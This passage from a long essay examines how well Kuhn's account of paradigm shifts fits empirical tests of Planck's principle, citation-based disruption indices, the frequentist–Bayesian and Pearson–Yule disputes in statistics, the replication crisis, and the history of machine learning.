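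This reply makes the book consistent with *Structure*, but if two or three worried physicists are enough for a crisis, a historian can find one before almost any new theory. The order of events is also a problem. Kuhn's theory leads one to expect a crisis to come from a puzzle that nobody can solve, but the physicists' difficulty came from one that Planck had solved. His law fitted the measurements very well, and physicists only later saw that it threatened classical physics.

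### Planck's principle

Planck also made the famous claim, in his scientific autobiography, that a new truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it, not because the opponents are convinced. Kuhn quoted the remark in *Structure*, although he thought most scientists eventually accept the new theory. Researchers can test Planck's claim more easily than the rest of Kuhn's pattern, because they can find out how old scientists were, when they died and what they published.

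In 1978 David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested whether age affected scientists' acceptance of evolution. They used scientists' writings from 1859, when *On the Origin of Species* appeared, to 1869 to find out whether and when each accepted that species evolve. Those who still rejected evolution were on average about ten years older than those who accepted it, but the age ranges overlapped so much that age explained less than a tenth of the variation. The medical humanities journal Hektoen International, which gives the sample as 78 scientists, slightly overstates the result by reporting that age had no influence. The study also covered only the belief that species evolve, which many of Darwin's contemporaries accepted while doubting natural selection, his main explanation of it.

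Studies of other cases had similar results. Diamond found in 1980 that age made little difference to whether economic historians accepted statistical methods, and Peter Messeri found in 1988 that older geologists had accepted plate tectonics sooner than younger ones. So Planck's principle is a poor guide to which individuals will change their minds.

In 2019, Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin examined what happens to a field when its leader dies. They compared the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar fields whose leaders survived. After a death, the leader's former collaborators published about a fifth fewer papers in the field, while other scientists published over 8 per cent more. Papers by these other scientists drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

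This study confirmed only part of Planck's claim, although Li, Lin and Wu (2025) say in *Innovation by Displacement* that it confirmed the claim. The results suggest that an eminent scientist's presence discourages outsiders, but Azoulay and his colleagues measured who published and who cited whom, not what they believed. The newcomers may have introduced new problems without overthrowing anything. Kuhn's milder view, that most scientists can be persuaded and a few never are, is compatible with these results and with those about Darwin.

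### The disruption index

Researchers who want to study millions of papers rather than a few famous episodes have mostly relied on citations. Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith devised the best-known measure, the disruption index, for patents in 2017, and others soon applied it to scientific papers. It is meant to show whether later authors cite a paper instead of the work it was based on. The formula is

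CD = (i − j)/(i + j + k)

Here i is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, j is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and k is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper. The index runs from −1 to 1.

Suppose that 30 later papers cite a paper but none of its references, 10 cite both the paper and some of its references, and 60 cite only the references. The index is (30 − 10)/100, or 0.2. If the first two numbers were swapped, it would be −0.2, and the paper would count as consolidating earlier work. Researchers usually count citations over five years and call the result CD₅. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on DNA scores about 0.62, although it is doubtful whether their discovery replaced a paradigm.

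In a 2023 study of about 25 million papers and 3.9 million patents, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Funk reported that disruption had fallen steeply in every broad field they examined. Between 1945 and 2010 the average CD₅ of papers fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to zero in the physical sciences.

Critics think that faulty records and changing citation habits produced much of this decline. If a database has lost a paper's reference list, nobody can appear to cite those references, so j and k are both zero and the index is i/i, or 1. Vincent Holst and colleagues argued in 2024 that older records lack references more often, which makes early science look more disruptive than it was. Ashouri, Hajikhani and colleagues (2026) note in *Which Discoveries Are Paradigm Shifting?* that far more works score exactly 1 than score slightly less, which makes no sense if 1 marks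 the rarest kind of discovery. Park, Leahey and Funk replied that a decline remains after excluding works without recorded references.

In 2024, Alexander Petersen and two colleagues raised a separate problem they called citation inflation, which is that authors now cite more papers than they used to. In the example above, suppose that 10 of the 30 authors who cited only the new paper add one of its references to their longer lists, and that 40 more papers cite only the references. The index becomes (20 − 20)/140, or zero, although nobody has changed their mind about the new paper.

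A paper can also score high without displacing older work. Fang and Evans (2025), in *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science*, examined citations that count as disruptive because the citing paper does not cite the cited paper's references. In about 74 per cent of these cases, the citing paper also cited none of the later papers that built on the cited one. Its author had apparently taken a ready-made tool or result from elsewhere, as biologists do when they use a statistical program without citing the theory behind it. Fang and Evans's separate index for papers that start a line of research was better at identifying Nobel Prize-winning work.

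Even a genuine decline would neither count against Kuhn's account nor support it. Kuhn did not predict how often revolutions occur, and a rise in routine research is consistent with both gradual change and long periods of normal science between revolutions.

### Other ways to look for paradigm shifts

Ashouri and colleagues took from Kuhn the idea that a paradigm-shifting discovery has a large influence, is novel and makes earlier work obsolete. They ranked American patents from 1982 to 2015 on each quality, from 0 to 1, and combined the three ranks x, y and z with a generalised mean, ((xᵖ + yᵖ + zᵖ)/3)^(1/p). When p is 1, the result is the ordinary average, so a patent with ranks of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.40 scores 0.79. As p becomes very negative, the score approaches the lowest rank, 0.40. A very negative p best fitted the patents by members of the National Inventors Hall of Fame, which suggests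 that great influence does not make up for modest novelty.

If Hall of Fame patents had stood out on only one of the three qualities, that would have counted against the assumption that the qualities go together. But the study assumes that paradigm shifts exist and that a single invention can cause one. It also builds the rarity of paradigm shifts into the score, because a patent scores above 0.9 only if it is in the top tenth on all three qualities. If the qualities were unrelated, only one patent in a thousand would qualify.

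Li and colleagues examined 41 million papers from 1965 to 2024 to find where displacement comes from. Papers that cited unusual combinations of journals tended to be less disruptive, although many economists think that new ideas arise when people combine distant fields. Papers with high disruption scores usually displaced earlier work on the same topic. Their best illustration is Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, the starting point of computer science. Its seven references were all standard works of logic and mathematics, but Turing replaced their way of thinking about proof with one based on machines.

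This finding bears on Kuhn's claim that the people who overturn a tradition are those who know it thoroughly. It could have refuted the claim if combinations of distant fields had proved more disruptive. But it supports Kuhn only if authors stop citing a work because they have replaced its ideas. Authors also stop citing a work when everybody accepts its ideas, which is why engineers use Newton's second law without citing the *Principia*.

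In *A Semantic Geometry for Uncovering Paradigm Dynamics via Scientific Publications*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared the wording of 668,979 astronomy publications to avoid relying on citation counts alone. A language model turned each title and abstract into 768 numbers, so that similar texts received similar numbers. For each publication, they averaged the numbers of its references and, separately, those of the papers citing it. They called a publication consolidating if these two averages were more similar to each other than either was to the publication, and exploratory if they were less similar. They classed 92.0 per cent as consolidating, 0.8 per cent as exploratory and the remaining 7.2 per cent as balanced.

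The figures seem to confirm that most research is normal science, and a large exploratory share would have been evidence against this. But some of the result comes from averaging. Suppose each text is half shared topic and half material peculiar to itself. The peculiar parts mostly cancel in an average, so the average of ten references and the average of five citing papers have a similarity of about 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match. The single publication's similarity to either average is only about 0.65. The topic could therefore shift a good deal before a publication stopped counting as consolidating. Liu and colleagues obtained similar results when they replaced each average with the most central paper in the group, but that paper is also chosen for being typical. They say they measured small local changes, not revolutions across a discipline, and a steady series of such changes would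 fit Toulmin's account as well as Kuhn's.

*Citations Are Late* (Ustyuzhanin, Trofimova and Zuenko, 2026) comes closest to testing Kuhn's idea of crisis. It examines how researchers in language processing moved from recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time, to Transformers, which can relate all its words to one another at once. Language models classified the abstracts of papers from 2013 to 2022 by whether each relied on recurrent networks, disputed the need for them or reported their limitations. Two people also labelled about a hundred abstracts by hand, and the models' majority label matched their final label in 88 per cent of the relevant cases.

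Recurrent networks fell from 43 per cent of the papers in 2016 to 7 per cent in 2022, while Transformers rose from nothing to 47 per cent. Three versions of the disruption index stayed near zero throughout, so if this was a change of paradigm, the index did not detect it. But the share of abstracts relying on recurrent networks passed the researchers' threshold for an unusual change in early 2016, 25 quarters before anyone could have calculated CD₅ for the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer. The researchers acknowledge that most of this lead comes from the five-year wait that CD₅ requires. The signal came five quarters before the Transformer paper itself, though the signal's exact date is uncertain, since other reasonable settings put it as early as the beginning of 2015.

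The signal is also a strange warning of a revolution, because growing reliance on recurrent networks triggered it. That reliance reached a peak of 61 per cent, up from an average of about 20 per cent in the earlier comparison period, while abstracts that disputed these networks or reported their limitations never became common enough to pass the threshold. In image recognition, where deep networks replaced hand-designed features, open dispute passed the threshold early in 2013, one quarter after the deep network AlexNet had shown how well it worked.

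Ustyuzhanin and colleagues did not detect a loss of confidence in either field before a successful rival appeared. This is weak evidence against Kuhn's claim that crises usually come first. The researchers chose the two shifts because they were already famous, so the shifts cannot show what is usual, and people who write abstracts have little reason to mention doubts about the methods they use. Letters, referees' reports and rejected grant applications would be better places to look for a crisis. Pauli, for example, told a friend of his despair about physics but did not publish it in a journal.

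## Kuhn's framework applied to statistics

Statisticians have disputed the foundations of their subject in print for over a century. Their best-known dispute is about what probability is. Frequentists define it as how often something happens in the long run, and judge a method by how often it would mislead people who used it repeatedly. Bayesians also assign probabilities to hypotheses, and revise them with Bayes's theorem as data come in.

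### One data set, two analyses

Suppose a doctor tries two creams on 12 patients, one on each arm. Cream A works better in nine patients and cream B in three. Let θ be the probability that A works better in any one patient.

A frequentist asks how surprising the result would be if the creams were equally good, so that θ = ½. The probability that A would win at least nine times out of 12, called the p-value, is 299/4,096, or 0.073. By convention, many researchers count a result as statistically significant only if the p-value is below 0.05, so this result is not significant. But suppose the doctor had planned to continue until B had won three times, and this took 12 patients. The p-value is then the probability of needing at least 12 patients, which is 67/2,048, or 0.033. The result is now significant, even though the data are the same.

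A Bayesian starts with a prior distribution for θ. If every value from 0 to 1 is equally probable beforehand, the data raise the probability that A is the better cream from 0.5 to 0.954. The doctor's plan does not affect this result, because the probability of the data is 220θ⁹(1 − θ)³ under the first plan and 55θ⁹(1 − θ)³ under the second, and the constants cancel in Bayes's theorem. A different prior can change the result. A sceptic who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the creams were exactly equal, and spread the rest evenly over the other values of θ, would still see a 41 per cent chance that they were equal.

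Frequentists and Bayesians each think the other side ignores something important. Frequentists point out that researchers who may stop whenever they like can eventually get a significant result even from a useless cream, so it matters when they planned to stop. Bayesians reply that the evidence is what happened to the patients, and that the doctor's intentions are not part of it. In *Statistical reform and the replication crisis*, Colling and Szűcs (2018) describe the difference as one of aims: frequentists give priority to controlling errors, while Bayesians have a formal way to measure the relative strength of evidence.

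### Whether the two schools are rival paradigms

Several writers have applied Kuhn to this dispute. In the dissertation *Articulation Theory and Disciplinary Change* (2001), Wilson treats frequentism as the dominant paradigm of the twentieth century and Bayesian statistics as its challenger since 1950, and asks how radical change can happen when a profession resists it fiercely. In *On Evolution of Statistical Inference* (2018), Fraser finds major Kuhnian paradigm shifts over several centuries.

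The astronomer Thomas Loredo (2012), in *Bayesian astrostatistics*, doubted that the growing use of Bayesian methods was a revolution. At a 1991 conference on statistics in astronomy, only two of the 22 published papers were about Bayesian methods, whereas 14 of the 32 invited talks at the fifth conference in the series, in 2011, featured them. But Loredo knew of no broad discipline in which they had replaced frequentist methods, or even come close. He did think that the two approaches were incommensurable, because frequentists and Bayesians mean different things by "probability" and judge success by different standards. Frequentists want good performance over many repetitions, while Bayesians want probabilities that are consistent with one another and apply to the case at hand.

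Loredo also describes a mistake that looks like a failure of translation. Astronomers often fit a model to their data, simulate many new data sets from the fitted model, and fit the model again to each one. The resulting estimates show how much an estimate varies from one data set to another. Some astronomers read them as showing where the true values probably lie, and draw their margins of error from them. Frequentists do not assign probabilities to true values, and Bayesians calculate those probabilities differently. The astronomers had answered a Bayesian question with a frequentist calculation, and some of their margins were wrong.

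Training and exemplars fit Kuhn's account too. Many students meet frequentist testing through Ronald Fisher's experiment with a woman who said she could taste whether the milk was poured before the tea. Bayesians have their own model solutions. In *Theory of Probability*, the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys reworked the standard problems of statistics using Bayesian methods, and Loredo finds Jeffreys's solutions considerably simpler than the frequentist ones.

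The history fits Kuhn's account much less well. Pierre-Simon Laplace was reasoning from data to the probabilities of causes before 1800, and frequentist methods displaced that approach only in the early twentieth century. If this was a revolution, the defeated approach later revived, unlike phlogiston theory. It has not since displaced frequentism, which *Towards Strong AI* (2024) still describes as the dominant school.

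The two sides can also translate much of what the other says. If A had done better in 720 patients out of 1,200, a frequentist would report a 95 per cent confidence interval for θ from 0.57 to 0.63, and a Bayesian with an even prior would report almost the same range. The frequentist means that the method captures the true value in 95 per cent of repetitions, while the Bayesian means that θ has a 95 per cent chance of lying in this range. Loredo cites theorems that guarantee such agreement for large samples when the number of unknowns is fixed, though not in some harder problems. Trafimow (2021), in *Philosophical or Empirical Incommensurability of Frequentist Versus Bayesian Thinking*, accordingly argues that a difference over the meaning of probability need not carry over into empirical work.

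Many statisticians use both Bayesian and frequentist methods. In *I declare the Bayesian vs. Frequentist debate over for data scientists* (2014), Irizarry agreed with a colleague that newspapers had manufactured the battle. Quillette's *The Great Statistical Schism* (2015) reports that most statisticians happily mix the approaches, but complains that they have therefore stopped asking which philosophy is right. The epidemiologist Sander Greenland, quoted in *Why I am not a “dualist” in the sense of Sander Greenland* (2013), wanted teachers to give every procedure both a frequentist and a Bayesian interpretation. In *Bayesian inferences and frequentist evaluations* (2026), Andrew Gelman revisits Donald Rubin's old suggestion that one can draw conclusions by Bayesian methods and then check how often such conclusions would be right.

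Kuhn's idea of incommensurable standards describes the dispute between frequentists and Bayesians well, but his idea of revolution does not. Both sides accept the same mathematics of probability and often fit the same models. They are more like members of one discipline who weigh its values differently than like the followers of Ptolemy and Copernicus, who could not both be right about whether the earth moves.

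### Pearson, Yule and the smallpox table

Sociologists have studied an older quarrel among statisticians more closely. Karl Pearson had developed the correlation coefficient for quantities such as height, and wanted an equivalent for characteristics that come only in categories. His former student George Udny Yule wanted one too, but the two disagreed about what it should measure. One of Pearson's examples used the following figures from a London smallpox epidemic of 1893.

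| | Recovered | Died |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated | 1,562 | 42 |
| Unvaccinated | 383 | 94 |

If a and b are the numbers in the top row and c and d those in the bottom row, Yule's coefficient is

Q = (ad − bc)/(ad + bc)

It is 0 if vaccinated and unvaccinated patients recover equally often, and 1 if every vaccinated patient recovers or every unvaccinated patient dies. Here it is about 0.80.

Pearson assumed that each pair of categories hides a continuous quantity, such as the strength to resist smallpox, and that the two quantities together follow a normal distribution, the two-dimensional version of the bell curve. The table then shows only which side of a cut-off each patient falls on. One chooses the cut-offs h and k so that the right proportions of patients are vaccinated and recover, and then finds the correlation r for which

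P(X > h and Y > k) = a/N

where X and Y are the hidden quantities and N is the number of patients. Statisticians call r the tetrachoric coefficient. Ekström (2011), in *The Phi-coefficient, the Tetrachoric Correlation Coefficient, and the Pearson-Yule Debate*, gives it as 0.6 for this table.

Yule (1912), in *On the Methods of Measuring Association Between Two Attributes*, objected that people who have died of smallpox are "all equally dead", so there is no hidden scale to estimate. He also argued that a measure of a remedy's success should not change just because a hospital gives the remedy to more of its patients. Yule's Q meets this requirement, because multiplying a row or column by any number leaves it the same, but Pearson's coefficient does not. In one of Yule's invented examples, the four entries in the table are 3,000, 2,000, 2,000 and 3,000. Multiplying the top row by 19 and then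 the left column by 11 leaves Q at 0.38 but lowers Pearson's coefficient from 0.31 to 0.19.

Pearson and his colleague David Heron published a reply of almost 200 pages in 1913. They held that death and recovery are a rough measure of how severe an attack was, and that immunity from vaccination also comes in degrees. They also argued that Q had no reasoned theory behind it.

Donald MacKenzie explained the disagreement by what each man wanted to do with his coefficient. As a eugenicist, Pearson needed to show how strongly people inherit many kinds of characteristics, including mental ones that nobody could measure on a scale. In 1903 he used teachers' ratings of schoolchildren to argue that siblings resemble each other as much in ability and temperament as in physique, with coefficients of about 0.5 for both. The argument works only if a coefficient calculated from categories means the same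 as one calculated from heights. Yule, who did not share Pearson's enthusiasm for eugenics and often worked on practical questions such as vaccination, had no such need. MacKenzie also connected eugenics with the interests of the professional middle class, whose abilities eugenicists rated highly. The case suited the strong programme because it seemed to show that social interests had shaped the content of mathematics as well as its uses. It also suited finitism, since the earlier use of "correlation" did not settle how to apply the word to categories such as "living" and "dead".

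Historians have disputed the link with eugenics. Magnello (1999), in *The Non-Correlation of Biometrics and Eugenics*, points out that Pearson took over Francis Galton's eugenics laboratory reluctantly, as a favour, and that its staff relied mainly on family pedigrees and death rates. Pearson chose his coefficient to suit the type of variable. He also used the tetrachoric coefficient outside eugenics. According to the James Lind Library's *A statistical note on Karl Pearson’s 1904 meta-analysis*, he applied it in 1904 to data on inoculation and called for an experiment in which every second volunteer would receive the vaccine.

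Magnello's evidence shows that MacKenzie exaggerated how much the laboratory depended on this coefficient, but some of it supports his argument. She describes a 1910 lecture in which Pearson compared the correlations between siblings, from 0.43 to 0.65 for characteristics such as height and eye colour, with correlations of 0.11 or less between children and their surroundings. He concluded that environment had less than a fifth of the influence of heredity. Pearson needed every coefficient to be on one scale to make this kind of comparison.

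A. W. F. Edwards, a geneticist and statistician, raised a different objection when he reviewed MacKenzie's 1981 book in *Hereditary Genius*. He thought the chapter on Pearson and Yule broke new ground, but called the book's social theory unnecessary, "for where it is successful it is obvious". He also noted that the theory did little to explain Fisher, who shared Pearson's eugenics but went far beyond him in statistics. Fisher's case is a serious difficulty for a general theory of interests, but a weaker objection to MacKenzie's account of the quarrel between Pearson and Yule.

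Yule could test Pearson's assumption, and this is the most important fact that an explanation by interests leaves out. He took Pearson's own table of eye colours for 1,000 fathers and sons, which had eight shades from light blue to black, and divided it into light and dark in sixteen ways. If the hidden quantities had followed a normal distribution, the coefficient should have stayed roughly the same. It ranged from 0.27 to 0.58, and Pearson had published 0.55. Eugenics may explain why Pearson wanted one scale for everything, but Yule's result gave people of any politics a reason to doubt that he had found it.

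Ekström thinks the quarrel was largely unnecessary. He proves that, once the row and column totals are fixed, the tetrachoric coefficient and another measure Yule discussed, the phi coefficient, determine each other, so choosing between them is a matter of preference. But researchers often compare tables with different totals, and then the choice can matter a good deal. Yule compared smallpox patients in Sheffield, Leicester and two London hospitals. The association between vaccination and recovery was 0.90, 0.86 and 0.80 by Q, and 0.48, 0.23 and 0.41 by the phi coefficient, so Leicester ranks second by Q but last by phi.

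### Breiman's two cultures

In 2001 Leo Breiman, a Berkeley statistician who had spent years as a consultant, described another division in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*. Members of the "data modelling" culture, which he thought included 98 per cent of statisticians, assume that a simple random process, such as y = a + bx + error, produced the data. They estimate a and b and draw conclusions from the estimates. Members of the "algorithmic" culture treat the process as unknown. They look for any rule that predicts y from x, and judge it by how well it predicts cases they did not use to construct it.

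Breiman complained that data modellers treat conclusions about their model as conclusions about nature. Several models may fit the same data equally well but imply that different variables matter. He also thought that the demand for simple models reduced accuracy. On the records of 155 hepatitis patients, the usual model's predictions of survival were wrong in 17.4 per cent of cases. His own random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, was wrong in 12.3 per cent.

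The journal published four replies. David Cox, a leading British statistician, preferred to start from a scientific question rather than from the data, and pointed out that people often need predictions for conditions unlike those in which they collected the data. Bradley Efron of Stanford thought the point of science was to open black boxes, and warned that new methods always look better than old ones at first. Bruce Hoadley, who had worked on credit scoring, and Emanuel Parzen were more sympathetic, although Parzen thought there were more than two cultures.

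Efron gave an example in 2020 that supports Cox's warning. He used a random forest to distinguish men with prostate cancer from healthy men by the activity of about 6,000 genes. When he chose the test cases at random, it misclassified only 2 per cent of them. When he built it from the men who entered the study early and tested it on those who came later, it misclassified 24 per cent. The algorithm had apparently relied on patterns that did not last. Gelman wrote in 2021 that Breiman had been right about flexible prediction but wrong to dismiss Bayesian methods, which do not require anyone to believe that the model is true.

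Breiman's cultures look like disciplinary matrices because they differ in their exemplars, training and ideas of a good result. But unlike Kuhn's rival paradigms, they share a measure, since anyone can compare two methods by their errors on the same unseen cases. They disagree about how much that comparison settles. Statisticians have also begun to combine the approaches, producing work that Breiman would have had trouble assigning to either culture. In 2025, for example, Noah Hollmann and colleagues described a neural network that they had trained to approximate Bayesian predictions for real data sets, using millions of artificial ones generated from models they had specified.

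### Fitting and checking a model

In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010), Gelman and Cosma Shalizi apply Kuhn's ideas on a much smaller scale, to individual statistical models. They liken model fitting to normal science. Statisticians who apply Bayes's theorem within a model take its assumptions for granted, as normal scientists do with a paradigm, and learn only which values of its unknowns are most probable. Gelman and Shalizi liken model checking to looking for anomalies. Statisticians simulate data from the fitted model and check whether the simulated data resemble the real data. If they don't, the model may need to be replaced.

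Suppose that 20 patients take a drug, and that the first ten recover and the next ten do not. A simple model gives every patient the same unknown chance of recovery. Bayes's theorem gives an estimate of about a half for that chance, whatever order the recoveries came in, so calculation within the model will not reveal a problem. But there are 184,756 ways to arrange ten recoveries among 20 patients, and only two put all the recoveries together at one end, so data simulated from the model would almost never look like this. A statistician would suspect that the drug had gone stale, or that the later patients were sicker, and would build a model in which the chance of recovery can change.

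Gelman and Shalizi think that revolutions of this sort happen at every scale, from one every few minutes in an examination problem to one every few decades in a major scientific consensus. They limit the analogy because Kuhn would have regarded most changes of model as puzzle-solving within a paradigm, and they consider their views "much closer to Popper's than to Kuhn's". The example shows why, because the simple model fails before anyone has proposed another, whereas Kuhn held that scientists give up a paradigm only for a rival. Statisticians can drop a model without having a replacement because they can still practise their profession, even if they lose an afternoon's work.

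They also reject Salmon's proposal that scientists could use Bayes's theorem to choose between paradigms. A paradigm is compatible with many specific theories, so it is unclear what it predicts. Bayes's theorem also cannot raise a probability that starts at zero, so scientists who come to believe a paradigm must have given it some probability before anyone had thought of it. *Bayesian Classification of Astronomical Objects* (2013) is more optimistic. It treats a paradigm as the part of our beliefs that we keep fixed in ordinary work, and proposes a numerical measure of counter-evidence to show when anomalies are accumulating. This measure could help scientists recognize problems with the old paradigm, but it could not supply a new one.

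### The replication crisis

In 2015 a large team of psychologists reported repeating 100 published studies. They found statistically significant results in only 36 per cent of the repetitions, compared with 97 per cent of the original studies. Similar failures in other fields persuaded many researchers that the usual way of producing findings was unreliable.

In his essay *The competing narratives of scientific revolution*, Gelman calls this a revolution, though a far more trivial one than Darwin's or Einstein's. In the old paradigm, as he describes it, researchers collect whatever data are convenient, find statistical significance in a series of experiments, and publish. Nine significant experiments in one paper looked like overwhelming evidence, because luck alone would produce them only once in 20⁹ (512 billion) attempts. But researchers can choose which patients to exclude, which outcomes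 to report and which groups to compare. Someone who could try 20 independent analyses of each experiment would have a 64 per cent chance of finding a significant result by luck in any given experiment, and about a 1 in 54 chance of finding one in all nine.

Gelman distinguishes four stories that people told about these events. In the oldest, the scientist is a hero who discovers nature's secrets. In the second, science is broken because journals and universities reward striking claims over careful work. Defenders of the old methods answered with a third, that science was fine and a few failures were part of normal science. When this did not persuade people, some defenders turned to a fourth, attacking the critics as bullies and even "terrorists".

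Gelman thinks the revolution was avoidable. Researchers could have accepted the criticism, dropped their weakest findings and gradually improved their measurements. In his account, reform turned into revolution because established researchers resisted, and they resisted because they stood to lose more than their past results. Critics were telling them that their recipe for producing publishable papers did not work. This explanation resembles Kuhn's account of why scientists hold on to a paradigm, but adds their career interests. Gelman was a participant in the dispute, however, and was among the people under attack.

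Much of what happened looks like a crisis in Kuhn's sense. Researchers lost confidence in solutions they had accepted, argued about fundamentals and turned to the philosophy of statistics. But the anomalies were unusual, because they were failures to reproduce published results rather than observations that contradicted a well-developed theory. The critics also mostly appealed to old rules. In a comment on Gelman's essay, Mayo points out that Fisher and the other founders of frequentist testing had already warned against choosing results after seeing the data. On her view, researchers had broken the rules of the old statistics rather than discovered that the rules were wrong.

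The critics have not agreed on a successor either. Colling and Szűcs report that some recommend replacing frequentist statistics with Bayesian methods. Others want researchers to register their plans in advance, so that readers can tell which analyses the researchers chose before seeing the data. Mayo sees a tension between these reforms. Many Bayesians hold that the plan has no bearing on the evidence, as with the 12 patients and their creams, and readers who agree have less reason to ask for a registered plan. Gelman, whose Bayesian methods include checks of the kind Mayo wants, recommends careful measurement and comparisons within the same person, but admits that he is "not quite sure what the new paradigm is".

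## Kuhn's framework applied to machine learning

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs improve at a task by finding patterns in data. Most of its practitioners share the outlook of Breiman's algorithmic culture, and many believe that their field had a revolution in 2012, when a neural network won an image-recognition contest. A neural network is a calculation made of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds them up and sends a result to the next layer. Training means adjusting the weights until the network's answers are close to the correct ones, and deep learning is the use of networks with many layers. Whether 2012 brought a revolution in Kuhn's sense depends on what the paradigm was, and people disagree about that.

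### Where to look for the paradigm

Cristianini (2014), a computer scientist at Bristol, thought that researchers often absorb a field's assumptions and values from its success stories, which show them what kinds of question and answer are appropriate. In a paradigm shift they replace these stories, and their goals and methods change too. He examined the longest-running conference series in AI and described the latest shift as a move towards data-driven methods. In the 1980s a typical success was an expert system, a program that applied hundreds of rules its makers had collected by questioning specialists. By the 2000s it might be a program that had learned to translate from millions of sentences already translated by people. Cristianini's article appeared in a collection from a conference held in August 2012, a month before the picture contest, so the shift he described was under way before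 deep learning became popular.

In *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, Dotan and Milli (2020) looked at "model-types", families of methods that extract patterns in the same way. Neural networks are one model-type, and support vector machines, which separate two classes by the boundary with the widest gap on either side, are another. If model-types are treated as paradigms, the revolution in machine learning began in 2012. Researchers committed to a model-type choose problems that it handles badly and try to improve it. When it fails, they change its settings or ask for more data and computing power, much as Lakatos's scientists protect a hard core.

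A third candidate is a practice shared across different types of model. In *Lecture 1* (Carnegie Mellon University, 2021), Cosma Shalizi explained that statistical learning starts with a class of models, a data set and a way of measuring how bad a prediction is. Researchers pick the model that best fits the data, but they care about how well it will predict new data from the same source. They need not believe the model is true. Shalizi said that the field did not exist in 1980 but definitely did by 1995.

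| Candidate for the paradigm | Date of the main change | Place of the 2012 result |
|---|---|---|
| The field's success stories | Before 2012 | Another data-driven success |
| The dominant model-type | 2012 and after | Start of a revolution |
| Judging any method by its predictions on new data | Between 1980 and 1995 | Normal science |

Historical accounts disagree in the same way. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) dates the machine-learning paradigm to the late 1980s and 1990s, when data became plentiful and programs began to learn rules that researchers had previously written themselves. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *Communications of the ACM* that neural networks did not at first drive AI's turn to probability. Jones, in *How We Became Instrumentalists (Again)*, traces the culture of prediction back to the 1950s. Mitchell, however, says in the 2026 series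 *The History of Machine Learning with Tom Mitchell* that people tried for fifty years to write intelligent programs by hand and discovered only about a decade ago that training them was easier and more successful.

Kuhn's advice to identify the community before its paradigm removes much of this conflict. Specialists in machine learning had been training programs for decades before most other AI researchers did. The change in 2012 was much bigger for computer vision researchers who had spent their careers designing ways to describe edges and textures than for people who already judged every method by its errors on unseen cases. *The New Associationism* (2026) treats the success of deep learning as a vindication of the statistical approach to learning, which makes sense if the broader practice is the paradigm and the neural network is one of its products.

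### The perceptron controversy

Neural networks had already gone out of favour once. In 1958 the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron, a network that learned to sort patterns into classes. His most prominent critic, Marvin Minsky, who founded the AI laboratory at MIT, favoured symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate explicit symbols according to rules. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in *Perceptrons* that networks with one layer of adjustable weights cannot do certain simple tasks.

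One such task is to output yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. A unit with weights w₁ and w₂ outputs yes if the weights of the inputs that are on add up to more than a threshold t. It needs w₁ > t and w₂ > t to output yes for each input alone, and t ≥ 0 to output no when both are off. But then w₁ + w₂ is also greater than t, so the unit wrongly outputs yes when both inputs are on. A second layer solves the problem because one unit can detect whether at least one input is on and another whether both are. But nobody at the time had a good general method for training several layers, and Minsky and Papert guessed that adding layers to the perceptron would be unproductive.

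The sociologist Mikel Olazaran's *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996) disputes the usual account that Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's proofs ended research on neural networks until the 1980s. Olazaran argued that researchers could interpret the proofs in several ways. In his view, the pessimistic reading became official because symbolic AI was gaining funds, institutions and authority, and that reading helped justify its position. When neural networks revived in the late 1980s, people rewrote the history of the debate.

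Olazaran's study resembles Collins's work on gravitational waves, and the same distinction helps in judging it. The theorem about single-layer networks was never open to negotiation, but the proofs did not establish whether larger networks would have the same difficulty. Symbolic AI's growing power probably helps explain why people came to treat a guess about larger networks as an established result. But researchers also had a practical reason to work on something else, since they could not train those networks. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation, a way to calculate how each weight contributes to the error, could train hidden layers to represent useful features. This gave researchers a reason to return to neural networks that did not depend on anyone's institutional position.

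### How benchmarks produced agreement

Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, used interviews, archives and computational analysis to divide the history of AI into three periods. Until about 1987, government agencies gave researchers large grants and little supervision, and rival camps pursued their own theories of intelligence without resolving many of their disagreements. After the results, including those of symbolic AI, disappointed the agencies and funding fell, the US government pushed the field towards measurable progress on tasks of military and commercial interest. Deep learning became dominant from 2012.

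The instrument of the second period was the benchmark, a collection of examples with known answers. Researchers train their programs on one part of the collection and score them on another part, which the programs have not seen. They can then compare methods without agreeing about what intelligence is. Koch and Peterson note that standardised evaluation reduces the ambiguity that Collins called the experimenters' regress. Weber and his critics would have had much less to dispute if they had agreed on such a test beforehand.

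Kuhn's account fits part of this history, since benchmarks let AI researchers agree about good solutions without sharing a set of rules. But Kuhn attributed the progress of mature sciences partly to their insulation from society, whereas Koch and Peterson found that AI made its most dramatic progress after, and largely because, it let outsiders set its agenda. Outside interests therefore had a lasting effect on the field's standards, although they did not decide which program got the best score.

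Koch and Peterson call the result a "monoculture". They argue that researchers concentrated on ever-larger neural networks and neglected approaches that might have been easier to explain or used less electricity, much as a farmer who grows a single crop may get a large harvest but lose other useful plants. They also hold that deep learning won because it benefited most from large data sets and faster computers, not because of any major intellectual advance. That goes too far, because many researchers, as Dotan and Milli point out, consider one technical change essential to the revival of neural networks. Older networks often passed each unit's sum through a smooth S-shaped curve. AlexNet, the network that won in 2012, instead replaced negative sums with zero and left positive ones unchanged, which made training much faster.

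The statistician David Donoho also thinks deep learning usually gets too much credit for recent progress. In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), he attributes the speed of that progress to shared data, shared code and open contests, which together let anyone repeat a rival's result and try to improve on it. This fits the view that the lasting paradigm is a way of judging methods.

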